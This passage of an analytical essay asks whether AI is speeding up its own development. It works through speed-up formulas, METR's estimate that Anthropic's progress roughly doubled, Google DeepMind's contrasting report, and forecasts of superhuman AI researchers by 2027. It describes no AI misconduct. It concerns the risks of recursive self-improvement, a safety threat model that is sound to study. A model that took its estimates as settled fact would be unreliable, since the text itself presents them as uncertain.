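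Or AI could do the research needed to build training for whatever is missing. If models were bad at interpreting results, for example, a team of AI agents could write thousands of descriptions of experiments with hidden flaws, mark the next model's attempts to find them, and train it on the successes. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) count AI that creates or selects better training data as a form of recursive improvement, and think it is plausibly happening already. Noticing what is missing and recognising good answers takes some judgement, but people can supply that at first, and a few good researchers could direct a lot of automated work.

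Only transfer depends on claim C. Someone who accepts the ensemble hypothesis and thinks a model has to acquire every skill separately can still expect AI to take over AI research, provided that acquiring skills comes to require few enough resources.

### Improvement without a single improver

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) developed a model of this kind several years before language models could do much research. In this model, AI consists of many services that each perform a task, such as translating between languages. Research and development also consists of tasks, so AI can automate those too. Eventually there is a service for developing new services, and the whole collection can do almost anything people ask of it.

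Improvement in Drexler's model is recursive because better tools help to build better tools, but no single agent has to understand and rewrite itself. Drexler also separates learning from competence, as AlphaZero's designers did in practice when they used one method to train three narrow networks. In the earlier notation, the service for developing services can raise the domain-specific skill $k$ in any domain where someone wants it, even without a shared capacity $g$.

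Leading developers have since put programming, mathematics and office work into the same broad models, so Drexler's picture of separate services looks dated. But this doesn't refute his main point, that AI can speed up its own development without a core of general intelligence. A harder problem for his account is that nobody can train a new service to do good work until some person or service can recognise it.

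One could reply that a system able to produce any skill on demand already has a core. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, discussed this with a commenter online when AI could automate only a little of a researcher's work. Cotra had written that someone stumbling upon "a deep core of intelligence" probably wouldn't suddenly make AI much more general. This surprised the commenter. The ability to automate AI development seemed to them like a central example of a deep core, because it makes many other abilities far easier to get.

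Cotra disagreed. Coding models already did some parts of the work, and Cotra expected later ones to do more parts, and more complex ones, possibly quite quickly. Cotra didn't expect a long period in which little happened "until something snaps into place". Cotra also distinguished finding a new core from gradually improving existing ones.

The two meant different things by "core". A workshop that can make any tool is extremely useful, and it is a core in the commenter's sense. But claim B would require the tools to have some component in common, and a hammer and a microscope made there may not. The commenter's kind of core is also compatible with the ensemble hypothesis.

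Events since then fit Cotra's expectation about the speed of the change fairly well. According to Kwa, each contributor at Anthropic produced 2.5 times as much code in the last quarter of 2025 as in a baseline from before 2025, 5.8 times as much in the first quarter of 2026, and 8 times as much in the second. This is very fast, but AI took over a growing share of the work rather than taking it over suddenly after a long wait.

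### How much the slow parts matter

Premise 3 needs some arithmetic. If AI makes a share $p$ of the work $s$ times as fast and leaves the rest alone, then

$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80 days of the work ten times as fast. Those 80 days become 8 and the other 20 stay the same, so the project takes 28 days, about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so AI could make it at most five times as fast.

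| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That share 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

If AI speeds up only half the work, making that half a hundred times as fast instead of ten times adds little to the overall speed, but it adds a lot if AI speeds up 95% of the work.

But the other 20 days may shrink too. If AI halves them, the project takes 18 days and is 5.6 times as fast. Researchers can also reorganise their work when experiments are easy to set up, testing ten ideas instead of spending a week arguing about which is best. The extra code then makes up for some of the missing judgement, although ten experiments use more compute than one.

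Kwa uses Anthropic's code output to estimate how much of this reorganising is possible. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time on code, and that every piece of research needs fixed amounts of code and other work. Even infinitely fast coding could then at most double their research, and so at most double the code they need. But Anthropic's code output rose eightfold, so either much of the extra code is of little use, or researchers can partly replace other work with code.

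A standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas function, allows for such replacement:

$$Y = q_c^{\,\beta}\, q_o^{\,1-\beta}$$

Here $Y$ is the research a person produces, $q_c$ is the amount of code, $q_o$ is the amount of everything else, and $\beta$ is the share of time that coding took before AI. If $\beta$ is a half and only the code grows, by a factor of eight, then research grows by $8^{0.5}$, or about 2.8. Kwa also tried a more general formula in which code can be a better or worse replacement for other work, and found that this changes the answer surprisingly little:

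| How well code replaces other work (elasticity) | Speed-up in coding needed to explain the output | Share of time now spent coding | Speed-up in research per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly (0.5) | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| Moderately (1) | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| Well (2) | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

If code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers would write eight times as much of it only if coding had become extremely fast, and they would still have plenty of time for the other work. If code is a good replacement, they would spend most of their time coding, so a smaller speed-up would explain the same amount of code.

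The eightfold figure is the weak point of the calculation. AI may write more lines than a person would to do the same job. In an earlier METR trial, developers who could use AI added perhaps 1.8 times as many lines. Correcting for that, and assuming that AI speeds up important code less than routine code, lowers Kwa's estimate to between 1.8 and 2.1. People may also write programs they don't really need because it has become easy and fun. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that AI helps only with code. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and others at METR disagree with it.

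Making researchers faster doesn't speed up AI progress by the same factor, because they also need compute for experiments. Kwa cites a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research is proportional to $L^{0.55} K^{0.45}$, where $L$ is how fast researchers work and $K$ is compute. If researchers work 2.8 times as fast with the same compute, research goes about 1.8 times as fast. They would have to work 3.5 times as fast to double the pace of research. Compute therefore limits what better code can achieve, but it is also growing. Kwa estimates that it roughly triples each year, which by this formula would speed up research by a factor of 1.6 every year without any help from AI.

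### Has AI progress sped up?

The most detailed outside investigation so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks looking at internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results, which compare progress since October 2025 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025:

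| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

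METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more than AI in late 2025. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of public models alone could fit a one-time jump with no lasting change of pace, but that Anthropic's unreleased models make that explanation hard to sustain.

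This is good evidence that Anthropic's models are improving faster, but it leaves premise 2 open. The index mostly measures well-specified tasks with clear answers, where AI was already known to be improving quickly. It also measures only what the research produced, so it can't show whether any speedup from AI came from choosing better experiments or only from writing the code for experiments that people chose. The internal evidence might settle this, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore have to take the 80% figure largely on trust.

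Anthropic's own statements have moved in the same direction. Its safety policy sets a threshold for progress that AI has "dramatically accelerated". The company meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause. In its public risk report in August, the company stated that AI had sped up its research considerably but hadn't yet doubled the pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version called a speedup by a factor of more than 2 plausible, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's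 early warning threshold.

Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The announcement is therefore partly a forecast, and we shouldn't count it as a second measurement that confirms METR's.

Reports from staff are weaker evidence still. In a March 2026 survey of Anthropic's employees, the median reported increase in output from AI was fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, this would mean AI was as useful as letting every technical employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking, and calls that very unlikely. METR (2026) had similar doubts about an earlier staff survey because of its small sample,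 coarse questions and framing. In METR's trial with software developers, people thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The trial used early 2025 models, but it shows how badly people can misjudge their own speed.

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at Google DeepMind, although AI had automated some components. Decrypt reported in October that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and that the company attributed Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment. Meanwhile, the proportion of code changes with heavy AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September.

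These two findings are compatible. If coding were 30% of the work and became twice as fast, the work overall would be only 1.18 times as fast, which would be hard to see in a capability index. People were also still needed for 88% of the changes, which suggests that the time saved on each was modest.

On 29 November, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities. The company had released four Gemini 4 models in just over five weeks. He was referring to AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, not AI that builds them alone. AI could also be a major factor without progress speeding up, if new ideas are getting harder to find and progress would have slowed without it. Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement, and the frequent releases may partly reflect commercial decisions. The October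 report is better evidence, though it describes an earlier period.

### What a doubling would imply

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if METR is right about Anthropic, researchers there must have sped up by far more than a factor of two.

A model's capability depends on both training compute and methods, and AI helps mainly with methods. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute for the largest training runs has been growing by a factor of about 3.75 a year and the efficiency of methods by about 3, for a combined factor of roughly 11. Doubling the pace means fitting two years of progress into one, so the yearly factor must rise to 11 × 11. If compute keeps growing as before, methods must improve about 3.2 times as fast to supply all the extra growth. Cotra assumes slightly different figures and gets 2.5 to 3 times, then widens the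 range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Researchers also need compute to test new methods. If labour and compute matter equally, the pace of progress rises only with the square root of the speed of labour, so researchers would have to work 4 to 9 times as fast to double or triple it. As they use up the easy ideas, they have to work faster still to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore suggests a speed-up of about 10 times, as if every researcher had ten days for each day outside the company. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

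This is far from the 3.5 that Kwa thinks would double the pace of research. The estimates differ partly because Cotra allows separately for training compute, which faster researchers don't increase, and for ideas getting harder to find. Both calculations use simple formulas that nobody has tested at such speeds, so a tenfold speed-up is only a rough guess.

If it is correct, though, it bears on research judgement. By the earlier formula, work can't become ten times as fast if more than a tenth of it takes as long as before. Choosing problems and interpreting results surely used to take researchers more than a tenth of their time. So AI would have to be helping with those tasks, or plentiful code and experiments would have to be reducing the need for them. Either would support premise 3, and direct help with judgement would also support premise 2.

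Whether the acceleration sustains itself depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose the first doubling of AI's ability takes 12 months, and each doubling makes research twice as fast. If each doubling also needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, the doublings take 12 months, 9 months, 6.75 months and so on, and infinitely many of them would fit into four years. If each needs 2.5 times as much, they take 12 months, 15 months, then 18.75 months, and progress keeps slowing down even though AI keeps getting better at research.

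The faster pattern must stop at some point, because nothing real can double infinitely often. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to slow such growth into an S-shaped curve, but they say nobody knows at what level it would flatten. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year. METR's finding is the most direct evidence for premise 3, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

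### Two sets of forecasts

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario about rapid self-improvement, moved its forecasts much earlier after METR's assessment. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses a "Superhuman AI Researcher" as its milestone. A company reaches it roughly when it would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. All the forecasters now think this will probably happen in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, the forecaster who expected it soonest gave only a 50% chance that it would happen before 2029.

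They calculate from METR's figures that AI alone makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of their original scenario. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

In their August method, which depends heavily on programming, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*) estimate when AI could replace a leading company's software engineers by extrapolating how much it speeds them up. They assume that the speed-up minus one doubles at regular intervals. For example, if engineers are now three times as fast with AI as without it and the doubling time is four months, they will be five times as fast after four months, nine times after eight and seventeen times after a year.

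But to replace researchers, AI needs research judgement as well as programming skill. METR's figures don't measure judgement, so a forecast of 2027 assumes that judgement won't lag far behind skill at well-specified tasks, or that AI companies can train it quickly. The forecast doesn't require skill to transfer from mathematics, since direct practice at research would be enough to develop judgement.

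In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of prediction) when AI will beat professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median answers of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming that this happens this century.

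Some of the gap exists because the two groups answered different questions. The first AI Futures milestone concerns a single occupation, whereas the panel's concerns all of them, so the panel's date depends on the slowest occupation. The panel also answered before METR's assessment and before AI proved the Riemann hypothesis. But these differences can't explain the whole gap, because the AI Futures forecasters think AI may well beat top experts at nearly everything within about a year, which is a higher standard than the panel's.

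The panel's dates are hard to defend if ability transfers strongly between domains. According to claim C, a model that could replace the best AI researchers should already be fairly good at most other intellectual work. The dates make more sense if developers have to train AI separately for each occupation and the necessary practice is slow to arrange. But the median combines many people's answers, so it doesn't reflect a single line of reasoning, and some members may have expected AI research to take longer.

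The AI Futures forecasters can reply that automated researchers would quickly build the missing training. That is plausible for occupations where simulations or old records can supply the answers. But learning to advise a manager might require waiting months to see how the advice worked out, and adding more AI researchers wouldn't shorten the wait. The less a model's other skills help it with such work, the more of this slow experience it needs. So even if AI takes over its own development without claim C being true, transfer could still determine how soon it masters everything else.
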